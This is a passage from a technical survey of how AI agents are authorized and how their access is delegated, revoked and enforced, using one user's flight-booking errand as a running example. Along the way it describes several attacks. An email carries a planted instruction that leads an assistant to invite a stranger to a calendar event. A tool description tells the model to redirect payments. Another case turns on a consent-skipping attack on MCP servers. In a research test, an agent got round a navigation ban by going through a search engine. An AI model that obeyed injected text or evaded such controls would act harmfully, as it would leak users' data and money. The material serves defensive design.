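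Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* gives several reasons:

- The provider may limit what each client can do or how often it can call. These controls can fail if tokens arrive by a route the provider didn't expect.
- The provider's logs may attribute a request to the wrong party, which makes an incident harder to investigate.
- A thief with a stolen token could use a tool server that forwards tokens unchecked to extract data.
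- If several services accept the same token, an attacker who breaks into one can use its tokens at the others.

The prohibition doesn't specify how the tool server should obtain the second token. *OAuth in MCP* (tianpan.co, May 2026) describes every enterprise integration as improvising this step and notes an open request for MCP to support token exchange for it. The July version permits the tool server to act as an OAuth client of the provider but doesn't prescribe a method. The tool server could ask Ana for a second consent or, if the provider supports token exchange, exchange its evidence of her first consent for a new token. A worse option is one master account with access to every customer's calendar, which would comply with the ban on forwarding but put the tool server in the position of Hardy's compiler.

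Separate tokens don't help if an attacker can skip the consent page. Model Context Protocol describes an attack on tool servers that use one client ID for all their dealings with a provider:

1. Ana connects her calendar through the tool server. The provider stores a cookie in her browser to record that she has approved the tool server's client ID.
2. An attacker registers a new client with the tool server, gives an address of their own for receiving codes, and sends Ana a link.
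3. Ana clicks on the link. The provider finds the cookie and skips its consent page.
4. The tool server sends a code to the attacker, who exchanges it for a token that gives access to Ana's calendar.

PKCE doesn't prevent this, because the attacker started the request and so has the right verifier. The tool server must keep its own record of which clients each user has approved, and ask Ana to approve any new client before contacting the provider.

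### A grant that Ana signs herself

With ordinary OAuth, an airline relies on an authorization server's word for what Ana agreed to. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose that users sign the grant themselves. Their design builds on OpenID Connect, an extension of OAuth that lets people use one account to log in to many sites. The assistant would carry three credentials:

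- The user's ID token identifies Ana. Her login provider signs it, just as it does when she logs in to a website.
- The agent-ID token identifies the assistant and can describe its abilities and limitations.
- The delegation token authorizes the assistant to act for Ana. She signs it, and it refers to the other two, for example by including their hashes. It states what the assistant may do and when the authority ends, and can include a summary of the goal and an address for reporting what the assistant did.

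Ana would log in to her provider, register the assistant there and sign the delegation token. An airline that trusts the provider could check the three resulting credentials before selling a ticket. South and colleagues use a flight purchase to explain why they prefer this kind of delegation to putting a card number in the prompt. The booking service would store the card and enforce the spending limit, so neither task would depend on the model's behaviour.

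The agent-ID token can describe an agent's limitations, which a scope can't. In one of the paper's examples, a doctor's AI assistant logs in to a patient portal with the doctor's credentials. The assistant can read only text, so it bases its diagnosis on the written records and misses a specialist's video assessment. It adds a note that it didn't use all the available information, but the doctor overlooks the note. If the assistant had presented an agent-ID token stating that it couldn't process video, the portal could have flagged the case for human review.

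The design has practical drawbacks. Ana needs a signing key and software that keeps it safe, which the OAuth flow doesn't require. Using the same ID token everywhere also makes it easier to trace her activity across services. South and colleagues suggest verifiable credentials as an alternative, which can disclose only selected facts, but acknowledge that these would take extra work to deploy widely. Ana's signature also shows only that she approved the text of the grant, not that she understood it. South and colleagues recommend structured rules for the resources an agent may use, because a phrase such as "private emails" is too vague to enforce reliably.

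### AAuth

Some specialists think OAuth is the wrong starting point. One of them is Dick Hardt, whom IETF's *Web Authorization Protocol (oauth) Internet Drafts* lists as a co-author of the next version of OAuth. Hardt (2026), in *AAuth Protocol*, proposes a new protocol in which every running agent has its own key and signs every request. A person server, which the user chooses, represents the user to other companies. Ana's assistant could buy a ticket as follows:

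1. The company that provides the assistant gives it an agent token, which ties its key to its identifier.
2. Ana's person server gives it a person token for the airline. This identifies Ana but doesn't authorize anything.
3. The assistant asks the airline for access. The airline replies with a resource token, which is a signed statement of the access that the purchase needs.
4. The assistant sends the resource token to the person server and can explain why it needs the access. The person server decides or asks Ana, and then returns an auth token for that airline.
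5. The assistant signs its purchase request with its key and includes the auth token.

The airline signs the statement of what the purchase requires, so an attacker can't substitute another service partway through. Under OAuth, the service checks tokens but never signs anything.

In the protocol's simplest mode, the assistant presents only its agent token, and the service uses that to decide whether to allow the request. This is safer than a copied key, but as Zagidulin and Caballero point out, it is still ambient authority. The service can't tell whether the assistant is making a request for Ana or because of somebody else's message.

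The person server can also require a mission. The assistant describes what it plans to do, and Ana can ask questions about it before she approves. The approved mission includes this description and a list of tools. A hash identifies the mission, so nobody can replace its text unnoticed. The person server keeps a log and compares each request with the mission. In Hardt's August draft, the assistant finishes by sending a summary, which Ana can accept or answer with further questions.

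### Hardt's case against OAuth

Hardt argues that OAuth assumes a developer who knows in advance which services a program will call and registers with each of them, whereas agents find services as they work. Hardt cites as evidence MCP, which adopted OAuth and immediately needed a way for clients to register automatically. Each server then gave the same agent a different identity.

The July version of MCP partly addresses this by discouraging automatic registration and recommending that a client use one web address as its identity everywhere. But that address identifies the assistant as a product, not the copy working for Ana. OAuth can also address Hardt's complaint about bearer tokens by using DPoP to protect them, though MCP doesn't require DPoP.

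Hardt's argument about purpose is harder to answer. Software can check whether an agent has permission to buy flights, but not whether a $10,000 flight is reasonable for a weekend trip. He thinks Rich Authorization Requests can't solve this problem across many services, because clients and servers would have to agree on a format for every kind of permission. A mission doesn't need a shared format because only the person server has to interpret it.

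A mission may be worse for Ana's price limit, though, because "at most €400" would be a phrase in a description, and a person or a model would have to apply it to each request. A number in a structured field needs no interpretation. AAuth also allows exact rules, which the service's own policy engine would check, but the airline would still have to support a price limit. A sensible division would put the price limit in a field and use the mission for questions such as whether the assistant may search Ana's old emails for her travel dates.

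The signatures must cover a request's method, host and path, but ordinary services choose whether to require a signature over its content too. An airline that wants proof that the assistant asked for a €389 ticket must therefore require the signature to cover the content.

The design also concentrates a lot of information in Ana's person server, which could see which services her assistant uses and why. Hardt lists the server's value as a target among his security concerns. In return, services can receive less information about the agent. In three of the five modes in the September draft, no token that the service reads identifies the agent. In those modes, the airline would know it was dealing with Ana's agent but would have to ask her person server which one.

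### How settled the proposals are

AAuth is an individual's draft submitted to the IETF. Anyone can submit such a draft, and it expires after six months unless its author renews or replaces it. AAuth's details are still changing. In the 6 August version, services could see the agent's identifier in all four modes. The 25 September version has five modes and hides the identifier from services in three of them.

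OAuth 2.1 has more backing, since an IETF working group is developing it, but it too was still a draft in 2026. It would require PKCE for all clients and remove the option for an app to collect the user's password, but it wouldn't require proof of possession. Zagidulin and Caballero expect most well-secured OAuth 2.0 systems to need only minor changes.

*Mission-Bound OAuth Profile* proposes a compromise that keeps OAuth but adds missions. The client would describe the user's intent in its request. The authorization server would convert that description into Rich Authorization Request data, store a record of the mission and refer to it in every token. The server would also check the mission's status before renewing or exchanging a token. This could close the gap that refresh tokens leave in Ana's 24-hour limit, because the client couldn't renew its access after her mission had ended. Existing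 services could accept these tokens without changes, which makes adoption easier, but a service that ignores the new fields won't enforce them.

### What a valid token proves

Suppose the assistant reads an email that looks like a booking confirmation and contains a planted request to "confirm" the trip by inviting a stranger to the calendar event. The assistant creates the event with Ana's flight details and adds the stranger as a guest. Her calendar company then emails the details to the stranger.

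Every check on the token succeeds. The authorization server issued it for this tool server, it hasn't expired, and its scope covers creating events. If it has an `act` field, the company also knows which assistant made the call. If the request includes proof of possession, the company can be fairly sure that no thief copied the token. None of this shows that Ana wanted the stranger to have her flight details. She agreed to let the assistant manage her events, before either of them had seen the email.

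A narrower token would help in some cases. If the service had a separate scope for inviting guests, the assistant wouldn't need it, so its token could leave it out and the call would fail. But the airline's €400 token, like a policy with the same terms, would still allow a ticket for the wrong weekend.

A token could also contain a statement of purpose, such as the goal summary South and colleagues suggest. The calendar company would still have to judge whether the invitation fitted that purpose, without having seen Ana's request or the email. Hardt argues that sending missions to services would leak private information and be "a false promise of enforcement", since services lack the context to apply them. This argument seems right for judgments about purpose, but not for simple limits such as a maximum price.

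The tool server should therefore refuse any call without a valid token, but the app that runs the assistant shouldn't treat a valid token as permission to make the call. The app has Ana's request and can record which text the assistant had read before it added the guest, so it is much better placed than the calendar company to stop the invitation.

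## Passing authority on to further agents, and taking it back

Suppose Ana is flexible about her dates, and her assistant hires another company's search agent to find the cheapest flight. The search agent needs to see when she is free, but it doesn't need to pay, create events or read her mail. Ana's original terms let the assistant create calendar events but not look at existing ones, so it can't show anyone her free dates until she grants it that permission.

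*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed architecture for multi-agent systems, applies the same rule to scope, budget and lifetime. None of these may exceed the limits of the parent grant unless the extra authority comes from an independent source. Passing on less authority than one received is called attenuation, and the grants from Ana down to the last agent form a delegation chain.

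### The subset rule

A grant can be treated as the set of all requests it permits. If *G*<sub>1</sub> is Ana's grant to the assistant, *G*<sub>2</sub> the assistant's grant to the search agent, and so on, the chain is valid when

$$G_n \subseteq G_{n-1} \subseteq \dots \subseteq G_1$$

The last agent's effective authority is whatever every grant in the chain allows:

$$A_n = G_1 \cap G_2 \cap \dots \cap G_n$$

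In a valid chain, this intersection is simply the last grant. It matters when an agent tries to give away more than it has. Suppose the search agent brings in a third agent to watch fares and writes it a careless grant:

| | Ana to assistant | Assistant to search agent | Search agent to fare agent | Fare agent's effective authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar | See free dates, create events | See free dates | See free dates, read event titles | See free dates |
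| Spending | One ticket, at most €400 | €0 | €50 | €0 |
| Ends | 09:00 on 8 December | 11:00 on 7 December | 13:00 on 7 December | 11:00 on 7 December |

The chain permits only the operations that appear in every grant, up to the lowest limit on amounts and until the earliest expiry time. Software that checks the chain can enforce these limits and let the fare agent see Ana's free dates. Or it can reject the whole chain because one grant was too wide, which exposes the mistake but may stop the errand.

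The subset rule doesn't limit the total authority granted to several agents. If the assistant hires two booking agents and lets each buy one ticket for at most €400, both grants are subsets of Ana's, but together the agents can spend €800. Zhou and Zhang describe this problem and propose a shared record in which an agent reserves the purchase before making it. Checking the record and making the reservation must be a single step, so that two agents can't both reserve the one ticket allowed.

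Retries can break the same limit. An airline that doesn't reply may still have sold the ticket. If the airline supports request identifiers, the agent can repeat the request with the same one, and the airline will recognise the duplicate. But the agent may instead try another seller, which has no record of the first request and may sell it a second ticket.

### Macaroons

Macaroons, which Birgisson, Politz and colleagues introduced in 2014, are tokens whose authority any holder can restrict, without contacting the issuing service, by adding conditions called caveats. A keyed hash protects the list of caveats. It turns a secret key and some text into a short code. Nobody can feasibly compute the right code without the key, and the code doesn't reveal the key.

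The calendar service starts with a secret key *K* and an identifier for the token. Each later code uses the previous one as its key:

$$s_0 = \text{HMAC}(K, \text{id}), \qquad s_i = \text{HMAC}(s_{i-1}, c_i)$$

Here *c<sub>i</sub>* is the *i*-th caveat. The token contains the identifier, all the caveats in readable form and only the latest code. For Ana's calendar, it could work like this:

1. The service computes *s*<sub>0</sub>, adds the caveat "ends 09:00 on 8 December" and computes *s*<sub>1</sub>. It gives the assistant the identifier, the caveat and *s*<sub>1</sub>.
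2. The assistant adds "see free dates only" and "ends 11:00 on 7 December", which produces *s*<sub>2</sub> and then *s*<sub>3</sub>. It gives the search agent the three caveats and *s*<sub>3</sub>.
3. The search agent presents the token. The service recomputes every code from *K*, compares the result with *s*<sub>3</sub>, and checks that the request satisfies all three caveats.

To remove the last caveat, the search agent would need *s*<sub>2</sub>, which it never received and can't work out from *s*<sub>3</sub>. It can add an "ends 13:00" caveat, but this has no effect because the 11:00 caveat still applies.

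Only someone with *K* can check a macaroon, so the airline can't verify one from the calendar service. But a caveat can require separate evidence from another service, such as proof that Ana approved a purchase. Zhou and Zhang's CAPMAS, a system for groups of agents, combines macaroons with a step that selects permissions to match the task. The hashes stop later agents from widening the grant, but they can't correct a first grant that was too wide.

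### Signed chains: zCaps and UCAN

Authorization Capabilities (zCaps) and the User-Controlled Authorization Network (UCAN) replace the shared secret with digital signatures. Each agent has a private key for signing and a public key that others use to check its signatures. The assistant's grant to the search agent might look like this as a simplified zCap:

```json
{
  "id":               "grant-2",
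  "parentCapability": "grant-1",
  "controller":       "search-agent-key",
  "invocationTarget": "calendar/ana/free-dates",
  "allowedAction":    ["read"],
  "expires":          "2026-12-07T11:00:00Z"
}
```

The assistant signs the grant and sends it to the search agent, without involving the calendar service. When the search agent makes a request, it signs the request and attaches the chain. The calendar service then checks that:

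- the chain starts with Ana's authority over her own calendar
- the key named in each grant signed the next one
- no grant is wider than its parent
- the key named in the last grant signed the request
- nobody has revoked any of the grants, and none has expired.

According to Zagidulin and Caballero, zCaps can narrow a grant to part of a resource by extending the resource's address, for example from `calendar/ana` to `calendar/ana/free-dates`. This works well only if the service organises its addresses that way. UCAN narrows commands instead, so `/calendar` covers `/calendar/free-dates` but not `/mail`, and it can also set conditions on a command's arguments. A zCap request must carry all the delegated grants, while a UCAN verifier may have to fetch earlier ones.

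Neither system has a standard term for Ana's €400 limit. The zCap format reserves a place for caveats, but deployed systems don't use it. UCAN defines how to write conditions but not a shared vocabulary for them. KYA-OS, which builds on zCaps, defines a maximum amount. It also requires agents to copy caveats they don't recognise into any further grant, so nobody can drop a restriction by claiming not to understand it. But KYA-OS can't narrow the resource itself, so a service would need a separate action name for reading free dates.

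### What a thief can still do

| | Removing a restriction | Using a copied token | Using a stolen private key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary macaroon | Impossible without an earlier code | Works for anyone, within its caveats | No private key needed |
| zCap or UCAN | Invalidates the signature | Fails without the agent's key | Works within the grant |

A thief who finds the search agent's macaroon in a log can read Ana's free dates until 11:00. A thief who copies a zCap or UCAN also needs the key to use it, but with both can do whatever the grant allows.

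A prompt injection can do harm without stealing the agent's key. If a web page misleads the search agent, the agent might send Ana's free dates to the attacker or sign a further grant to the attacker's key. Signing a grant requires no server, so the grant might go unnoticed until the attacker uses it. Keeping the key in a separate component would prevent this only if that component refused to sign grants to strangers. Zagidulin and Caballero note that KYA-OS lets the agent process hold its own key by default, while zCaps and UCAN leave the choice to developers.

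Attenuation limits the damage in all these cases. The attacker may learn when Ana is away, which could matter if they know her address, but they can't spend her €400.

### The Decentralized Identity Foundation's comparison

Zagidulin and Caballero assess seven designs against seven required criteria and one optional one, proof of possession. The table uses their verdicts of 17 November 2026. It combines zCaps and UCAN, which received the same verdicts:

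| Criterion | OAuth 2.0 and 2.1 | AAuth | zCaps and UCAN | KYA-OS | Cedar | AuthZEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes on narrower grants | Through the server only | Partial | Yes | Yes | Partial | No |
| Distinguishes the agent from the responsible party | Yes, with suitable client authentication | Yes | Partial | Yes | Yes, in its data model | Partial |
| Resists confused deputies | Partial | Yes, in three of four modes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
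| Expresses policies | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Yes | Partial, with draft extensions |
| Supports chains | Partial | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Works across organisations | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partial | Partial | No |
| Lets the holder or somebody in the chain revoke | Partial | Partial | Yes | Partial | Partial | Partial, in a draft |
| Proves possession of a key | Optional | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

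Capabilities are generally best for passing authority on safely, while identity-based systems are better for specifying who is responsible and what the rules are. KYA-OS identifies the responsible party, but its verifier has to fetch the delegation chain from a registry, and an agent can't revoke a grant it holds.

Zagidulin and Caballero openly favour capabilities, and their criteria reflect this. Five of the seven required criteria concern the mechanics of delegation, where capabilities are strongest. One of the designs, KYA-OS, comes from the foundation's own Trusted AI Agents Working Group. The comparison is a working-group draft that the foundation's steering committee has not yet approved. It assesses specifications and some code, not how well the designs withstand attacks in use. Some low scores reflect a different purpose, since AuthZEN was never meant to carry delegated authority.

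They recommend a more balanced approach than the scores suggest, with an identity system to establish who starts the chain, capabilities to carry the authority, and a language such as Cedar to express the restrictions. An agent could then prove that a new grant was a subset of its own authority before signing it, much as Progent checks policy changes. No standard yet makes these parts work together.

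### Whether every grant should be a subset

AAuth does not apply the subset rule to some chains. An assistant's own sub-agent must send its requests through the assistant, which can refuse or narrow them. But when agents from different services call one another, the user's person server gives each one its own grant, and a later grant may be wider than an earlier one. The AAuth draft, as quoted by Zagidulin and Caballero, calls judging each step against the user's mission "more flexible than algebraic attenuation rules".

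Suppose Ana's assistant books through a travel agency, whose agent has to give the airline her passport number. The assistant never needs the number. If all authority had to pass through the assistant, Ana would have to let it disclose her passport number just so it could pass that permission on. AAuth's person server could instead authorize the agency's agent directly, after checking whether the request fits her trip.

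A capability system can produce the same result if Ana signs a separate grant for the agency's agent. The extra authority then comes from Ana rather than the assistant, which is the exception that *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* allows. The disagreement is therefore about whether a server should have discretion to widen access on her behalf. A server can respond to circumstances Ana didn't foresee, but it may respond wrongly, and it must be available whenever an agent needs new authority. A subset check requires no judgment, but it can't detect a permitted disclosure that makes no sense.

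The safest combination for Ana is to apply the subset rule to her price limit and deadline, and to treat any new kind of access as a separate grant. The person server could approve routine requests and ask her about any that involve her passport.

### Why a ban on further delegation is hard to enforce

Ana might tell her assistant not to involve other agents. A service can reject any grant the assistant signs, but it can't stop the assistant from looking up her free dates and passing them to a search agent. The assistant could also make requests on that agent's behalf or share its own key with it. In each case, the service could identify only the assistant.

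Zagidulin and Caballero consider such bans a mistake because they hide delegation. They suggest that systems should also support a polite request, such as "please don't delegate outside this company". An agent could ignore the request but would ideally record why. None of the designs they compare supports such requests.

A ban can still be useful when other software controls the agent's surroundings. If the assistant can start sub-agents only by sending requests to its host app and has no other way to contact them, the app can block those requests. But such tight control would also prevent the assistant from consulting most outside services.

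### Kinds of delegation

Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, distinguish six kinds of delegation, which a system can combine:

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Full | The assistant may do everything Ana can do |
| Scoped | The search agent may only see her free dates |
| Conditional | An agent may read her work mail only from the office network |
| Depth-bounded | The assistant may hire a search agent, but the search agent may not hire another |
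| Temporal | The search agent's access ends at 11:00 |
| Group | A purchase from a joint account needs approval from both Ana and her sister |

Their system stores these relationships in a graph instead of in tokens. An agent may open a folder only if a chain of delegations leads back to a user who may open it, the agent has an active session in an area that includes the folder, and the delegation itself covers the folder. If Ana's employer removes her access to the folder, her agents lose theirs. Removing a delegation also takes effect at the next check, without waiting for a token to expire.

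The authors implemented the design with OpenFGA, an open-source authorization system. They proved that it preserves human users' existing permissions and measured its speed on large synthetic examples. The tests didn't measure how well people would choose among the six kinds. The design also assumes a central system that all the agents can reach, which suits one company better than an errand involving Ana, an airline and a search firm.

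Like policies that check only an agent's identity, the design also seems to leave a gap when one agent serves several people. The published session rules record which agent is running but not whose task it is doing, so an assistant that works for both Ana and Ben might be able to open Ana's private folder during Ben's task.

### Choosing an agent to trust

A correct delegation chain can still end with a bad agent. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) addresses the choice of agent and proposes that an assignment should state the agent's role, its limits, how often it must report, and how much freedom it has. Some agents would only carry out a fixed task. Others could divide their task and assign parts to further agents, but only if the delegator explicitly granted that right. The agent would also have to show certificates for the skills the task requires.

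Trust should match an agent's actual abilities, but these are hard to judge because models are often confident when wrong. Tomašev and colleagues therefore recommend dividing work until somebody can verify each part. Ana's assistant can check a fare with the airline, so it doesn't need to trust the search agent's prices much. An irreversible task, such as buying a non-refundable ticket, needs stricter controls.

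They also point out that an agent given less context poses less risk to privacy. This suggests a simpler solution for Ana's errand than any token. The assistant could choose three free weekends and ask the search agent to price flights for those dates. The search agent would learn much less about her calendar and need no access to it.

In a long chain, a small misunderstanding can also pass from one agent to the next, because each may accept any instruction that doesn't break an obvious rule. If Ana's "at most €400" becomes "about €400" on the way to the search agent, the change may not look suspicious to any of the agents. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to question ambiguous requests or ask a person, but they acknowledge that current models may be reluctant to challenge instructions. They base their framework on research into human organisations and don't test the complete system. They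 suggest skipping the full process for short, low-risk tasks because its checks take time and money.

### Expiry and revocation

The simplest way to end a grant is to let it expire. Every delegated zCap must have an expiry time, which also limits how long a service has to keep a record of any revocation. But if Ana changes her mind at 10:05, the search agent's token may still work until 11:00.

Many services verify a token's signature themselves without checking with the issuer that the token is still valid. Zagidulin and Caballero note that such a service will accept a revoked token until it expires. The service can check with the issuer on every call, but then each call depends on the issuer being available. AAuth has the same limitation, and its draft gives examples of tokens that last an hour.

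Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, suggest estimating the exposure as

$$\text{calls after revocation} \approx v\,(\text{TTL} + \delta)$$

Here *v* is the rate of calls, TTL is how long a service relies on an earlier authorization, and *δ* is how long the revocation takes to reach the service. An agent that makes two calls a minute under a one-hour authorization, with a five-minute delay, could make about 130 more calls after revocation. Shortening the authorization to five minutes reduces this to 20 but requires more frequent renewals.

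The systems differ in how they spread the news:

- With zCaps, anyone who controls a grant in the chain can report its revocation to the service that owns the resource.
- UCAN makes revocation a signed command but leaves its distribution to each deployment.
- KYA-OS publishes a status list for each grant. Its verifier treats an unavailable list as a revocation, which is safe but means that an outage can block legitimate work.
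- OAuth lets a client revoke a named token, but the standard doesn't require tokens derived from it to stop working.

All of these methods need a network connection at some point. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes another approach, in which an agent's credentials keep working only while its parent regularly proves it is still active. If the assistant shuts down or loses its connection, the search agent stops after a limited delay, even if nobody revokes its credentials.

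Sometimes it is better to suspend an agent's authority than to cancel it. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) distinguishes the maximum authority an agent has received from the part it may currently use. If the search agent behaves oddly, a system could suspend its access while somebody investigates.

### Cascading revocation and VERA

If Ana dismisses her assistant, the search agent should lose only the access it got through the assistant. Suppose Ana's calendar agent has separately authorized the same search agent to see her free dates. The obvious method, revoking every agent below the assistant, would end that access too, although Ana still wants it.

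VERA treats delegations as a graph with an arrow from each agent to those it authorizes. If *G* is the graph and *e* is the delegation being withdrawn, the agents that should lose authority are

$$T(e, G) = \text{reach}(G) \setminus \text{reach}(G \setminus \{e\})$$

The agents that lose access are those that a chain of delegations reached before the withdrawal but no longer reaches. The search agent keeps its access because the chain through the calendar agent remains. The graph has to cover a single permission, because otherwise a surviving grant to see Ana's free dates could preserve access to her mail.

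When two withdrawals happen at the same time, the system must calculate their effects together. If Ana dismisses both the assistant and the calendar agent, a system that calculates each withdrawal separately would wrongly conclude that the search agent keeps its access, because each withdrawal alone leaves the other route open. In tests on random graphs, Liu and colleagues found that calculating withdrawals separately missed at least one agent in 21.25% of cases on average.

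They also ran 25 combinations of workflow and input, 20 times each, in the agent framework LangGraph, and compared five methods on 1,960 withdrawals, including these three:

| Method | Exactly the right agents lost access | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| VERA | 100% | None, by its own definition |
| Revoke everything below | 35.7% | Cuts off agents that have another valid grant |
| Revoke only within one company | 49.0% | Misses agents at other companies |

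VERA scores perfectly because its formula also defines the right answer. How often the simpler methods differ from it is more informative, but this depends on how many agents share specialists. Liu and colleagues designed the workflows themselves, and 13 of the 25 combinations included a shared agent. In 18 suitable graphs from other developers' LangGraph applications, revoking everything below gave the wrong answer for 54.9% of the connections. Those graphs came from the applications' code, not from real withdrawals.

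Signed records let another company check the result without asking a central server. For a graph with 2,000 agents, the check took about half a second. VERA doesn't notify companies when a grant is withdrawn, so a company that hasn't heard will keep accepting it. Its formula also assumes that one valid route is enough, so it wouldn't suit Ana's joint account, where both owners have to approve.

### Work already under way

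Revoking a grant doesn't necessarily stop work that an agent has already started. Zhou and Zhang point out that what a withdrawal can achieve depends on how far the work has progressed. For Ana's errand:

| When Ana withdraws the grant | What can still happen |
|---|---|
| The search agent hasn't read her free dates | The calendar service can refuse the request |
| It has read them | Other controls can limit how it uses them |
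| A booking is waiting in a queue | The queue or the airline can refuse it, if it checks again |
| The airline has received the booking but hasn't replied | Only the airline can establish what happened or perhaps cancel it |
| The airline has sold the ticket | Ana may get a refund |
| Another company has received her itinerary | Revocation can't recall it |

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) examines a queued airline booking. The airline can still complete the purchase after a controller cancels the task, revokes the original token and confirms that the assistant has stopped running. Cancellation in MCP, and in the A2A protocol that agents use to work with one another, is only a request to stop. The queue may also have accepted the booking before the controller revoked the token.

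Their solution first ends the grant in a central record, so that nobody can issue new authority under it. Each service then sets up a barrier at the point where it would carry out an action, and refuses any later action that depends on the old grant. The services also account for bookings and messages already on their way, because two services could otherwise both report that they had no work left while a message was travelling between them. An agent with another valid grant can continue only after the system explicitly moves its work to that grant.

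Zhu and Wang tested this in a simulation without outside services. A scheduled action still went through in both runs that relied only on cancellation, and in one that ended the grant without setting up barriers. It failed in both runs that ended the grant and set up barriers. It also failed after a restart and when an old process tried again. These few tests show that the mechanism can work as designed, but not that airlines and other companies will support it.

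If a service can't report whether work is still pending, the system returns "indeterminate" rather than assuming success after a timeout. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* similarly proposes alerting a person if revocation takes longer than a declared limit. For Ana, an indeterminate result means the airline may already have charged her. Her €400 should stay reserved, and no agent should buy another ticket until the airline confirms whether the first purchase went through.

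## Checking actions and data while the agent runs

A policy, token or revocation has no effect until an enforcement point checks an action and refuses it. There are five places to put that check between Ana's assistant and the airline, and different information about what is happening is available at each.

| Where the check sits | What it sees | What it misses | What Ana has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
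| The agent's own framework | Her request, the text the assistant has read, each tool call and its arguments | What a tool does after it receives the call | The app's code and the tools' descriptions of themselves |
| A proxy before the tool server | Each call to that server | Her request, unless the app passes it on; calls that take another route | The proxy, and a network with no way around it |
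| The browser's network requests | What the browser sends to each website | The reason for a request; anything outside the browser | The browser, its extensions and a list of what each request does |
| The operating system | Files, programs and network connections | What the data mean, such as whether a payment is for a flight | The operating system and any container software |
| The service itself | The real price and the effect on her account | Her request and the text the assistant read | The company that runs the service |

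Checks near the agent can use the best information about what Ana asked for, while those near the service can use the best information about what will happen, including any card fee the airline adds. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) points out that a service behind a tool server may be unable to identify who is asking, because it receives operations only from that server.

### AgentBound: a container around the tool server

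Many MCP servers run on the user's own computer with all of the user's privileges. A server that looks up maps could read Ana's private files, whether through a bug or because its author intended it. Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2025), in *AgentBound*, put each server in a container, a closed-off environment that the operating system maintains:

1. The server's developer lists the kinds of access it needs in a manifest. The vocabulary resembles Android's app permissions, with entries such as reading files or connecting to the network.
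2. The user approves the details, such as which folder and which web address.
3. The container starts with no access, adds what the manifest and the user both allow, and blocks everything else.

Someone has to write a manifest for each server, though the server's code doesn't have to change. Bühler and colleagues had language models draft manifests for 296 of the most popular servers, then sent 96 of them to the servers' developers. Most didn't reply. Of those who reached a verdict, 17 accepted the draft and four rejected it, which gives the reported accuracy of 80.9%.

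Two of the researchers also wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers, and the drafts matched these on 96.4% of entries. That figure makes the drafts look better than they are, because most entries only record that a server doesn't need something, such as the microphone. The whole manifest matched for 28 of the 48 servers. Most of the errors were omissions, which would tend to break a server rather than give it too much access.

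Bühler and colleagues then ran 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections. They report that the container stopped the attacks in eight, stopped some of those in a ninth and missed the other five. One of the five was a server for telling the time, with a description containing an instruction for the model to redirect payments it made through a different server. The payment server was allowed to make payments, so neither server's container had anything to block.

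The protection adds little delay. Servers took between 0.1 and 0.4 seconds longer to start, and the average operation took at most 0.6 milliseconds longer. Ana would have to trust the Docker container software and the Linux kernel beneath it. She would also get no protection against a tool server that runs on the airline's computers, because a container on her machine can't confine it.

### AC4A: permissions on the thing itself

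If a policy blocks the assistant's calendar tool from reading July's events, the assistant may open the calendar's website and read them there. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) avoids this by attaching permissions to resources instead of tools. A permission pairs a resource with an action, such as reading the events of June 2026, and applies to both tool calls and web pages.

For a tool call, a function that the application supplies works out which permissions the call needs. AC4A then subtracts what the user has granted:

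$$\text{remaining} = \text{needed} \setminus \text{granted}$$

AC4A allows a call only if the agent's permissions cover everything the call requests. If the assistant asks for Ana's events from 20 June to 3 July but has permission to read only June, AC4A refuses the call because the first three days of July aren't covered. It can also show Ana which permission was missing. Before the agent sees a web page, AC4A puts dark boxes over the parts the agent may not use.

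Sharma and Grossman demonstrate this with an errand much like Ana's, involving Outlook's calendar, the travel site Expedia and a payment wallet. With permission to read June's calendar, the agent could find a free date but could not read July's or add an event. It could search for flights but needed separate permissions to book a particular one and to read the credit card. AC4A enforced these limits both on tool calls and in the browser. The researchers triggered the forbidden requests deliberately, so the demonstration doesn't show how often AC4A would stop a real mistake or interfere with real work.

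AC4A's main weakness is the mapping from buttons and calls to resources. Sharma and Grossman wrote a working map of Outlook's calendar without Microsoft's help, but a redesign of the page could break it, and page elements that the map doesn't mention stay visible. AC4A also can't yet compare amounts, so it would have to treat "checkout under €400" as a separate resource from "checkout". A permission lasts until somebody removes it, so permission to change one event on a given day would also let the agent delete another event on that day.

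### ceLLMate: checking what the browser sends

A rule about clicks is nearly useless, because a click at the same point on the screen may open an email on one page and delete it on another. Rules about navigation are also easy to get around. In *ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025), an agent barred from going directly to a site reached it through a search engine.

Their system checks the browser's network requests instead, since a click that changes something on a website normally has to trigger one. Each website would publish an "agent sitemap" listing what its requests do, such as viewing a basket or placing an order. The website or a trusted third party would also publish ready-made policies, and a language model would choose the ones that fit the user's task. The user confirms these policies, and a browser extension enforces them.

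This could enforce Ana's price limit better than a check on the model's arguments. In the Amazon example, the extension reads the total from the checkout page and compares it with the maximum before it lets the order through. An airline's checkout total would include the card fee, if the page shows it. However, ceLLMate grants nothing when a request doesn't name a website, so Ana would have to say which airline she wanted to use.

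Meng and colleagues tested three models on 209 tasks in shopping, travel and software development. Each model chose exactly the right policies for at least 94% of the tasks in every category. Shopping tasks with a limit to fill in, such as a maximum price, were harder. The models got both the policies and the values right in 81% to 97% of them.

To test enforcement, the researchers assumed that an attacker already had full control of the agent. They wrote 12 scripts that attempted harmful actions on GitLab, a site for managing software projects, under a policy that allowed only reading and writing issues. The extension blocked all 12. Because every script needed an action that the policy prohibited, the test confirms that the enforcement code works but doesn't measure how many attacks it would stop in use. The extension would not have stopped an attacker who only needed to post a comment.

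Loading a series of GitLab pages took 7% longer with 100 sitemap entries and 15% longer with 300. The extension doesn't check WebSockets, a kind of open connection that many sites use for live updates. If a sitemap leaves out or mislabels an action, users are no better protected than they are today.

### Two permitted steps and a forbidden result

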